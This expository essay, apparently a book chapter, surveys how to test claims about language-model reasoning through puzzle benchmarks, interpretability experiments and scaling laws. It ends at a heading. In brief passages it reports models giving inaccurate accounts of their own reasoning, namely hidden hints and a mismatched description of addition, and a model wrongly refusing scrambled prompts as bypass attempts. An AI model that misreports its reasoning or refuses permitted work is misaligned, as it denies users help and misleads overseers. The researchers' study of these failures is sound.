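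The 100-pair result refutes the claim that these models always fail on puzzles with long solutions, but it is weak evidence that they can search for a difficult solution. With four seats in the boat, one pair can row the others over one pair at a time without anyone being separated from their agent. This takes 197 crossings, but they repeat the same simple procedure. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings work.

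Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave Gemini the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, supplying the current position each time, so that no single answer had to be long. It still failed from about eight disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives the disks random labels, so that a memorised list of moves is useless, and includes a simple rule for choosing each disk in the prompt. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and the rightmost 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapses as the number of moves grows.

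If the models have the method and still fail, the likeliest remaining explanation is that they make slips in carrying it out. Suppose a model follows the right procedure and gets each move right with probability 0.99:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A graph of these figures would look like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every move. On this account, we should also expect the algorithm to help little, because the model already had a method.

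A constant rate of slips doesn't explain all the results, though. If the rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move, on average, in every long puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant rate also doesn't explain why the models write less reasoning near the point of collapse.

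If language models fail at long puzzles mostly because of occasional slips, checking each move should fix the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that splits the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and chooses each one by a vote among repeated calls to a language model. It solved the 20-disk version, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. If each call were wrong 1% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of nine calls would be wrong about once in 80 million moves. Voting would not have helped if the model had made the same mistake every time.

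MAKER refutes the claim that nothing built from a language model can carry out a very long procedure. It doesn't show that one model can do so alone, and people divided the procedure into single moves. Newer models still seem to fail when unaided. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, and again reports that performance collapses sharply as the puzzles grow.

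### Long problems that nobody has seen before

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a model can *find* a solution, because the solution is famous. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a task that a model can't have memorised. A program generates a random formula over zeros and ones with a long series of terms. Each term is 1 only if certain inputs are all 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of terms are 1. The model receives the terms found so far and a new batch of examples, and has to work out the next term.

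Suppose the only known term is "A and B". In one example, A and B are both 1 and the output is 1. The known term accounts for the 1, so the missing term must be 0 here. The model has to do this for every example and then find which inputs would produce the missing term's values. With 50 known terms, it has to work out all 50 contributions before it can isolate the missing term.

The known terms contain no clue to the next one, and the examples look more and more like coin tosses to anyone who ignores those terms. Neither recall nor a simple cue helps much, so some success on short formulas is good evidence that a model is using a procedure. As the formulas got longer, accuracy collapsed in both small and frontier models, though later in the frontier models. It did not collapse when the models could write and run code.

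This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only match patterns, because a model has to understand the task to write the right program. It is equally hard to reconcile with the claim that a model that can describe a procedure can also carry it out at any length. As with MAKER, the model still fails on its own, but a larger system that includes it does not.

Test results also depend on whether a model can write down its intermediate steps, so they are hard to interpret without knowing whether it could. *Think Fast* (2026) tests models without any written reasoning and finds that the best can reliably follow a chain of only five or six look-ups. Such a chain might start by finding a dog's owner, then the owner's sister, then the colour of her house.

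### ARC-AGI-3 and the system that took the test

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, comes closest to testing systems on unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026 and reported in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games. The best model in the paper's April revision, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so 0.50% does not mean that the model finished one game in 200.

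ARC Prize later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves.

Within six months of the March score, a later score contradicted the broad conclusion that language models can't learn new games. A narrower claim about Claude Opus 4.6 on that harness was unaffected, because the later score came from a different model.

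Astra's two scores come from the same weights on the same day, so the 37-point difference is due to the harness. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system from an embedded system, which is a trained system with access to resources such as tools or stored notes. Both of Astra's scores belong to embedded systems, since even the standard harness passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" is true with the adapter but not with the standard harness.

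It would be a mistake to conclude that the harness did 37% of the work. Stored reasoning is useful only if it contains something worth storing. An adapter might have done almost nothing for Claude Opus 4.6 if that model never worked out what the games were about, or it might have raised its score a great deal. To find out, someone would have to run both models with both kinds of harness:

| | Reasoning discarded after each move | Reasoning kept |
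|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not measured |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The missing figure matters for claims about progress. If it were 40%, much of the apparent leap since March would reflect the removal of a weakness that better software could have fixed in March, whereas if it were 1%, nearly all of the leap would come from the model.

Astra probably did not get its scores through simple recall, since ARC Prize keeps the test games from the public. However, developers had six months to train models on similar games, and Chollet, who wants to measure how efficiently a system learns, would count that practice as experience. Heuristics that work only for this style of game would also produce a high score. Testing the same version of Astra on new games with quite different kinds of rules would help to distinguish those heuristics from a general way of exploring.

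### Leaked questions, wrong measures and missing people

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible case in the AIME mathematics exams. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, while the models did worse. The 2025 questions had had less time to spread online, so leaked 2024 questions could explain the difference. Shojaee and colleagues offer contamination only as a possibility. The models may instead have found the 2025 questions harder for reasons that don't apply to people.

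Contamination can inflate a score without accounting for all of it. Suppose half the questions in a test of AIME maths problems have leaked into a model's training data, and the model gets all of those right and 60% of the others. It scores 80%, but would score about 60% on new questions of the same difficulty. Contamination would explain the 20-point drop, but not the remaining 60%. Guessing wouldn't explain it either, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time.

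Hussain and colleagues add that people also use memory in tasks that are supposed to measure reasoning, and that critics seldom show how much a model depends on memory. A mathematician who recognises a familiar kind of problem is still reasoning. A useful test measures how much of a model's accuracy remains when it can't answer from memory.

Fresh questions don't ensure construct validity, which is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Golikov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy in their experiment, mainly because it refused to answer most of the prompts with scrambled characters. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambling as an attempt to bypass them. The refusals are a real defect for someone who needs the answer, but they reveal almost nothing about Claude's mathematical ability. Similarly, when Długosz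 and colleagues changed the answer format, Llama-3-8B often returned nothing.

Researchers could reduce this problem by recording refusals, blank answers, unfinished answers and wrong answers separately. They would also have to check the correct answers, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi may come from a textbook and an answer to an old AIME problem from a website.

Many of these experiments also lack a human baseline. Golikov and colleagues describe unscrambling their texts as trivial for a person with pen and paper, and they used a program to confirm that each change was reversible. But a person unscrambling several hundred characters by hand would probably make mistakes too. Most people would make an error writing out the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle, and we don't conclude from this that they can't reason.

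The comparison group matters too. People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but not every person could necessarily solve them all. A system might therefore fall short of people as a group while doing better than most individuals.

### One hypothesis written out in full

Wu and colleagues' question can be asked about a current model in a form that meets the five requirements for a testable claim. The hypothesis is that GPT-6 Astra can apply a new addition rule as reliably as the ordinary one. Under the new rule, when a column adds up to ten or more, you write the last digit and carry a number other than 1. For example, if you carry 2 when adding 47 and 38, the ones column gives 15, so you write 5 and carry 2. The tens column is then 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, and the answer is 95 instead of 85.

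1. **Defined terms.** "As reliably" means that accuracy under the new rule is no more than 10 percentage points below accuracy on ordinary sums of the same length.
2. **A named system and conditions.** We use one dated version of Astra, with written reasoning but no code or calculator. It gets one attempt at each of 200 ordinary sums and 200 altered ones, all with random 12-digit numbers. For each altered sum, a program picks a number from 2 to 9 to carry.
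3. **A differential prediction.** If Astra has a procedure in which it can change the carrying rule, the two scores should be close. If it relies on heuristics tied to ordinary addition, the altered score should be far lower, and many wrong answers should contain an ordinary carry.
4. **A failure condition stated in advance.** A gap of more than 10 points counts against the hypothesis. If Astra scores below 90% on the ordinary sums, the test is void, because mistakes in basic addition could hide the effect of the new rule.
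5. **Checked auxiliary assumptions.** Single-column questions show whether Astra has understood the rule. We confirm that it can copy 12-digit numbers, that no tools are running and that the scoring program is correct. We also give both kinds of sum to adults with pen and paper.

If the adults and Astra both lose 15 points on the altered sums, the hypothesis has still failed as stated, but this is weak evidence for heuristics because the new rule may be harder to use. The case for heuristics is much stronger if the adults lose 2 points and Astra loses 40. If Astra loses nothing, a sceptic could object that its training may well have included a great deal of practice at following made-up rules, but the result would still support the hypothesis, because "a reusable procedure" here means a skill that works for a rule the model has only just read.

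## Tests of the mechanisms inside language models

Even if GPT-6 Astra got every sum right under the new carrying rule, we wouldn't know how it adds, and asking it might not help. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the total was near 92. Another used the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which didn't match what they had traced inside the network.

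### Changing one step and watching the answer

Timing and mistakes can distinguish two adding machines that give the same answers. Timing is little help with a language model, because the network does about the same amount of calculation for every token. Good models also make few mistakes to compare on easy questions. Researchers can instead find the internal activity that supposedly represents a step in the calculation, alter it, and check whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.

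Suppose two clerks can both name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The first has memorised that the answer for Dallas is "Austin". The second looks up the state, writes "Texas" on a slip of paper, and then looks up the capital of whatever state is on the slip. If we secretly replace the slip with one marked "California", the second clerk will say "Sacramento".

Once we find the slip, we still have to change it to learn whether the clerk uses it. The first clerk might also write "Texas" out of habit and never look at it again.

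### The Dallas experiment

Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. One artificial neuron is usually involved in many unrelated computations, so they couldn't just look for a "Texas neuron". Instead, they trained a second network, called a replacement model, to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, which the researchers identified by reading the texts that activate the feature.

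They then gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced how the features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that make the model say "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, without going through Texas. The model therefore used both recall and a two-step procedure to produce the answer, a possibility that people overlook when they argue about whether models reason or remember.

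This tracing describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it in the original model. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

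Finally, they asked the same question about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas question and activated the California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on the shortcut, this swap should have made little difference.

However, the researchers could choose how strongly to activate the new features, and some swaps needed stronger activation than others, particularly when the replacement was not a US state. Strong enough activation might produce the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, so a swap is better evidence of the model's normal mechanism if it works at about the features' natural strength.

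### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether a model that writes one word at a time looks ahead. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it didn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

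When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the changes worked only at the line break, as we would expect if the model made its plan there.

This refutes the claim that a model trained to predict the next word can't plan beyond it, but it doesn't show that the model always plans. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or their tools may have missed the plan.

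### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs. They report that they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then they capture only a small part of what the model is doing.

Suppose researchers examined 100 two-step questions, could interpret how the model answered 25 of them, and found a real intermediate step in all 25. The model could then be answering anywhere from 25% to 100% of the questions in two steps. The other 75 might be hard to interpret because the model answers them in a messier way.

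The replacement model doesn't fully reproduce the original, so the researchers fill the gaps with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. It also reuses the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one token to another, without explaining how the model computes them. In a study of how the model finds the opposite of "small", one crucial step seems to work by changing those patterns, so the method couldn't show it. Experiments on the original model can confirm that a step matters, but only if the researchers think to change that step.

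### A test based on global workspace theory

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) began with global workspace theory, whereas the work above required no theory of the mind. The theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that specialised processes do most of the brain's work in parallel, outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processes. We can then talk about this information, hold it in mind and use it for unfamiliar tasks.

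If a language model has something similar, a small part of its internal activity should do all these jobs, while routine processing carries on without it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this part by finding activity that disposes the model to say particular words. The state of the network at one layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. They measured how small changes in *h* affect the network's final state, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

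J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h).

With *J*, researchers can translate a state in the middle of the network into a list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the space of possible states. The J-space is the set of states that can be built from a few of these directions.

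To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how strongly each word is present, say 0.8 and 0.1, exchange the two values and leave the rest of the state alone. They tested five predictions, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Prediction | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports what is in the J-space | Ask it to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby |
| Instructions can bring a concept into the J-space | Ask it to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" appears |
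| Unspoken steps of reasoning pass through the J-space | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Many processes can use the same content | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, language and continent | All three answers change to match |
| Routine processing doesn't need the J-space | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while it continues a Spanish passage | It goes on writing fluent Spanish |

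The results were less consistent over larger sets of questions. On 50 two-step questions, swapping the middle step produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a larger version of the France test, with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. One reason may be that the method can only find concepts with single-token names.

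Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing any representation of a concept, inside or outside the J-space, would change the model's answer. They split the model's representation of each unspoken middle step into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers to the predicted ones. Swapping the outside part changed 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed. If changing any representation of the concept were enough, there would be no reason to expect these results.

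The Spanish passages provide the best evidence for a division between routine and flexible processing. "Spanish" was present in the J-space about equally often whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. Yet it continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into it, so it seems not to have used the J-space representation of the language for those two tasks.

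Two of the five predictions were less risky than they look. The researchers acknowledge that some connection between the J-space and verbal reports is to be expected, because they defined the J-space by its effect on what the model says. They also suggest that we could define automatic tasks as those the model can do without the J-space, which would make the prediction that automatic tasks don't need it true by definition.

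This second problem matters for their broader test, in which they removed the strongest J-space contents and gave the model 14 tasks. Performance held up on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions but fell on two-step reasoning, translation and summarising. It isn't obvious that translation is less automatic than a multiple-choice exam, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't tell in advance which tasks will need the J-space. Psychologists could classify a new set of tasks as automatic or not before anyone runs the experiment.

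### What the match with the brain leaves open

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, to comment on the finding. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call it a landmark but list several differences between Claude and a brain.

When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, brain activity suddenly surges and spreads after about a quarter of a second, a response called ignition. An image right at the threshold of awareness can trigger the full surge on one occasion and almost nothing on another. Dehaene and Naccache wanted to know whether content enters Claude's J-space in this all-or-none way.

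Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input codes for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the network's state reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled close to one country or the other. This switch resembles ignition, but it was nearly as sharp in the network's overall state as in the J-space. Any network that eventually has to settle on one word might show such a switch, with or without a workspace.

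The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory, which Dehaene and Naccache put at three or four items. About 25 word directions are active at once, though many are related, such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The difference was much smaller when the model read lists of unrelated words, with only about six present at a time across all the layers and one or two in any single layer.

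The brain's workspace keeps information active through loops between regions. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers, although it can write a token and read it back. Gurnee and colleagues also don't show that the rest of the network consists of separate specialised modules, which were the reason Baars's theory included a workspace.

The experiments are better evidence about Claude than about the theory. Global workspace theory is about brains, so finding no workspace in Claude would not have refuted it, and finding one gives it little support. Gurnee and colleagues add that some of their results also fit two rival theories of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache reply that the rival theories provided less concrete guidance about what to look for. That is a good reason to use global workspace theory as a guide, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

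The results also don't settle whether Claude has experiences, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* says. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is having it in the workspace, so on their view the finding bears directly on the question. But if experience is something more than that, the swap of "spider" for "ant" doesn't show that Claude has it.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text requires knowledge of the world, which suggests that a system trained to predict the motion of planets should learn about gravity. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer on planetary orbits.

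According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. But Kepler had described orbits as ellipses decades earlier, without this law. Someone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict where it will go next. The difference matters when the question changes. If the star's mass suddenly doubled, Newton's law says the force would double too, while the old ellipse would be no guide to the new orbit.

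Vafa and colleagues tested a trained transformer that predicted orbits very accurately. They gave it a small amount of information about a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined how it extrapolated. A model whose predictions already relied on Newton's law should have learned the new task easily. But when the researchers searched for a formula that matched the transformer's force predictions, they got what they call a "nonsensical" law.

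One such case refutes the claim that accurate prediction always requires learning the underlying law, but it doesn't show that transformers can't learn such laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why this transformer didn't, even with 20 billion tokens of data. One cause was that its input included a long history of positions, which is enough to fit a curve. The researchers represented positions as continuous numbers, added noise during training and limited the input to the most recent positions. The model then developed internal representations of Newton's forces. With so little history, calculating the star's pull is an easier way to predict the next position than fitting an ellipse.

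On the other side, Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen of a language model trained only on written chess moves. The model's internal state contained a map of the board and an estimate of the players' skill. Karvonen could make the model win more often by altering the skill estimate, so the model was using that estimate.

Whether a predictor learns the underlying structure therefore seems to depend on its training data and the available shortcuts. Researchers have to ask this question about Astra separately for each subject. Its training data surely included Newton's law of gravitation many times, but Astra could state the law perfectly and still predict orbits without using it.

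### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A chain of thought is ordinary text, so researchers can edit it without changing the network's internals. Asked how many rolls a baker has left after making 12 trays of 8 and selling 30, a model might write "12 × 8 = 96" and then "96 − 30 = 66". Researchers can change 96 to 86 and let the model continue. If it now answers 56, it was using the written number. If it still answers 66, it may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake. Researchers can also cut the text off after the first line and ask for the answer. If the model still answers 66, it didn't need to write the second line.

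Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests like these in 2023. How much the answer depended on the text varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less.

The model might also never have written the inserted mistake itself. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting a reasoning model's text just before a sentence and letting the model continue many times. They compared the final answers when the model's next sentence was similar to the original with the answers when it was different. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the final answer most.

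A chain of thought can affect the answer and still omit other things that affected it. In another 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A chain of thought is therefore an unreliable record of why a model chose its answer, but the results don't show that the rest of the reasoning was useless.

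Gurnee and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that written steps can replace work the model would otherwise do internally. When they removed J-space contents, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school maths problems if it had to answer immediately, but its performance fell far less if it could write out the steps. This fits the finding in *Think Fast* that models can follow only short chains of look-ups without writing anything down. A model may be able to answer the baker's question however we change its written reasoning, but it almost has to use what it has written to solve a problem with 50 steps. Tests on easy problems will therefore tend to understate how much models rely on their written reasoning.

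### From one model to the next

Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, and the main workspace experiments used models from 2025. Nobody has shown that Astra answers the Dallas question in the same way. Even within one family of models, swapping a middle step worked less often in Haiku 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5.

There is some evidence that models other than Claude also have a J-space. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic also commissioned, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face also reproduced a small example on an open model. But outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself because they don't have its weights.

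A theory of training might one day let researchers predict which mechanisms a model will learn, but for now they have to test each new model. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for a "physics" of learning to complement this "biology" of trained networks, but they describe current understanding as primitive.

OpenAI could do this for the altered addition rule. With a carry of 2, 47 + 38 equals 95. Researchers would ask Astra for the answer without written reasoning, look for an internal representation of the carried 2, and replace it with a 1. If Astra uses a procedure with a replaceable carry, the answer should change to 85. If the answer stays at 95, either Astra doesn't use such a procedure or the researchers changed the wrong representation, and they would need more experiments to find out which.

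## Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

Researchers can look for mechanisms inside a model only after it has been trained. But developers can often predict a large model's loss, its average penalty when predicting new text, very accurately before training, and they don't need a theory of the mind to do so. If they could predict abilities in the same way, a theory of the machine might be enough to judge claims about future AI systems, and disagreements among cognitive scientists would matter less.

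### Predicting the loss

A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's loss to its size, data or computation. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a),

where *C* is the amount of computation spent on training. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much computation the developer adds, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is". Developers find *E*, *A* and *a* by fitting the curve to smaller models.

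Suppose *E* is 1.7, the reducible part of the loss is 0.5, and *a* is 0.05. Ten times the computation multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the total loss falls from 2.20 to about 2.15. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.10. Halving the reducible part would take 2²⁰ (about a million) times the computation.

Joel Hestness and colleagues found curves like this for vision, language and speech in 2017, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues found them for larger language models in 2020. Developers now use these curves to plan expensive training runs, for example to decide how to split a fixed budget between more weights and more text.

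The best-known advance prediction comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after starting to train GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The law very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code that was excluded from the training data.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write code, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered a prediction for each group before training finished. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Most of the predictions were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

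These were risky predictions in Meehl's sense because each was a specific number. However, OpenAI published them together with the results and did not disclose how much computation GPT-4 used, so outsiders can't confirm that the predictions came first or redo the fit. The method also works only for problems that small models sometimes solve, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate.

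Extrapolation also failed on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### From loss to abilities

Suppose an answer needs 20 correct tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 0.90 per token, the whole answer is right 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 0.95 it is right 36% of the time, and at 0.99, 82%. A small improvement per token can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

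We also can't tell from the average loss which tokens a model has become better at predicting. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 on all of them. The model has gone from usually getting sums wrong to usually getting them right, but its average loss has fallen by only ln(9)/1000, or about 0.002. In the earlier example, ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 0.05, so a change this small could easily go unnoticed.

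A speaker in *GPT 4.5*, a transcribed discussion of GPT-4.5, said that each new GPT number meant roughly a hundredfold increase in computation. The discussion also includes the claim that "Lower test loss means greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways." Greater ability has often accompanied lower loss, but calling the link "mysterious" concedes that nobody has an equation relating loss to intelligence.

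### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which models seemed to gain an ability suddenly as they got larger. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums and multiplications until they reached 13 billion weights.

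Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design or its training to predict the next token, and proposed building a large model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3 but 540 billion weights, later did better than guessing, so the design was evidently not a barrier.

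Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that researchers had mostly created the apparent jumps in ability by their choice of score. Arithmetic tests usually give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored the GPT models' answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer. If the right answer is 4182 and the model writes 4172, with one token per digit, the distance is 1. On this score, the models improved smoothly as they got larger. Schaeffer's team also made vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher score.

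In the 20-token example, small models with per-token accuracies of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 would score 1%, 4% and 12% on whole answers. The next model's 36% may surprise someone who sees only those scores, but it can be predicted from the steady rise in per-token accuracy, which reaches 0.95.

This explains the shape of some curves, but the ability still matters when it arrives, because an invoice with even one wrong digit is wrong. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a strict score but gradually on another. The strict score is often the right one for deciding whether to use a model, while the gradual score is more useful for predicting what the next model will do.

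Partial credit can't explain every case. Wei and colleagues point out that many of their examples are multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it fell even while accuracy stayed near chance. This supports Schaeffer's view that models improve before their accuracy rises. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise.

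In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues dispute some of the smoother scores, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Lower scores are better. On a quiz with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, but neither model has any idea which answers are right. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly because a model is better calibrated, even if it is no better at identifying the right answers.

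Du and colleagues instead find that some abilities appear when a model's pre-training loss falls below a threshold, even with performance measured on a continuous scale. If that holds generally, we could predict a model's loss from its training computation, then use the loss to predict its abilities. But we would first have to find the threshold, usually by training a model past it.

A mathematical example also counts against the idea that every jump in ability is an artifact of the scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, whichever score we use. The threshold is predictable, because anyone who understands the task can work out how many layers it needs. A model that writes down intermediate steps might need fewer layers.

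Researchers disagree about how common real jumps in ability are. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, but the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the sudden appearance of abilities as still contested.

### Later attempts to predict task scores

The argument about emergence matters more because task scores often do not follow the loss in a simple way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

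Small experimental choices also changed the results. When researchers compared models with the same loss on ordinary web pages, those trained on one collection of web text looked better at answering questions in conversation than those trained on another. The order reversed when they measured the loss on computer code instead. Scores on a test of common sense improved steadily in one study but not in another, which used fewer answer choices and different models.

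Some of the irregular results may come from the experiments rather than the tasks. In one study, a reading test showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in another study that covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say better methods might make task scores more predictable.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by skipping the loss altogether. They trained models of up to 17 billion weights at Apple and predicted accuracy, *Q*, directly from computation:

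−ln Q = A / C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled *Q* so that random guessing scores zero. Suppose accuracy is 50% and *α* is 0.2. Then −ln *Q* is 0.69. Using ten times as much computation reduces it to 0.44, which raises accuracy to 65%. Another tenfold increase in computation raises accuracy to 76%.

The researchers fitted the equation to smaller training runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was nearly six points, on GSM8K's school maths problems.

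This is good evidence that task scores can be predicted over a modest range. But a factor of 6.7 is far smaller than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's HumanEval prediction. More importantly, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the equation only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their results therefore show how an ability grows once it has appeared, but can't be used to predict when it will appear.

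*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of fitting one simple equation, to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data, but like Centaur, it predicts results without explaining them.

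### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

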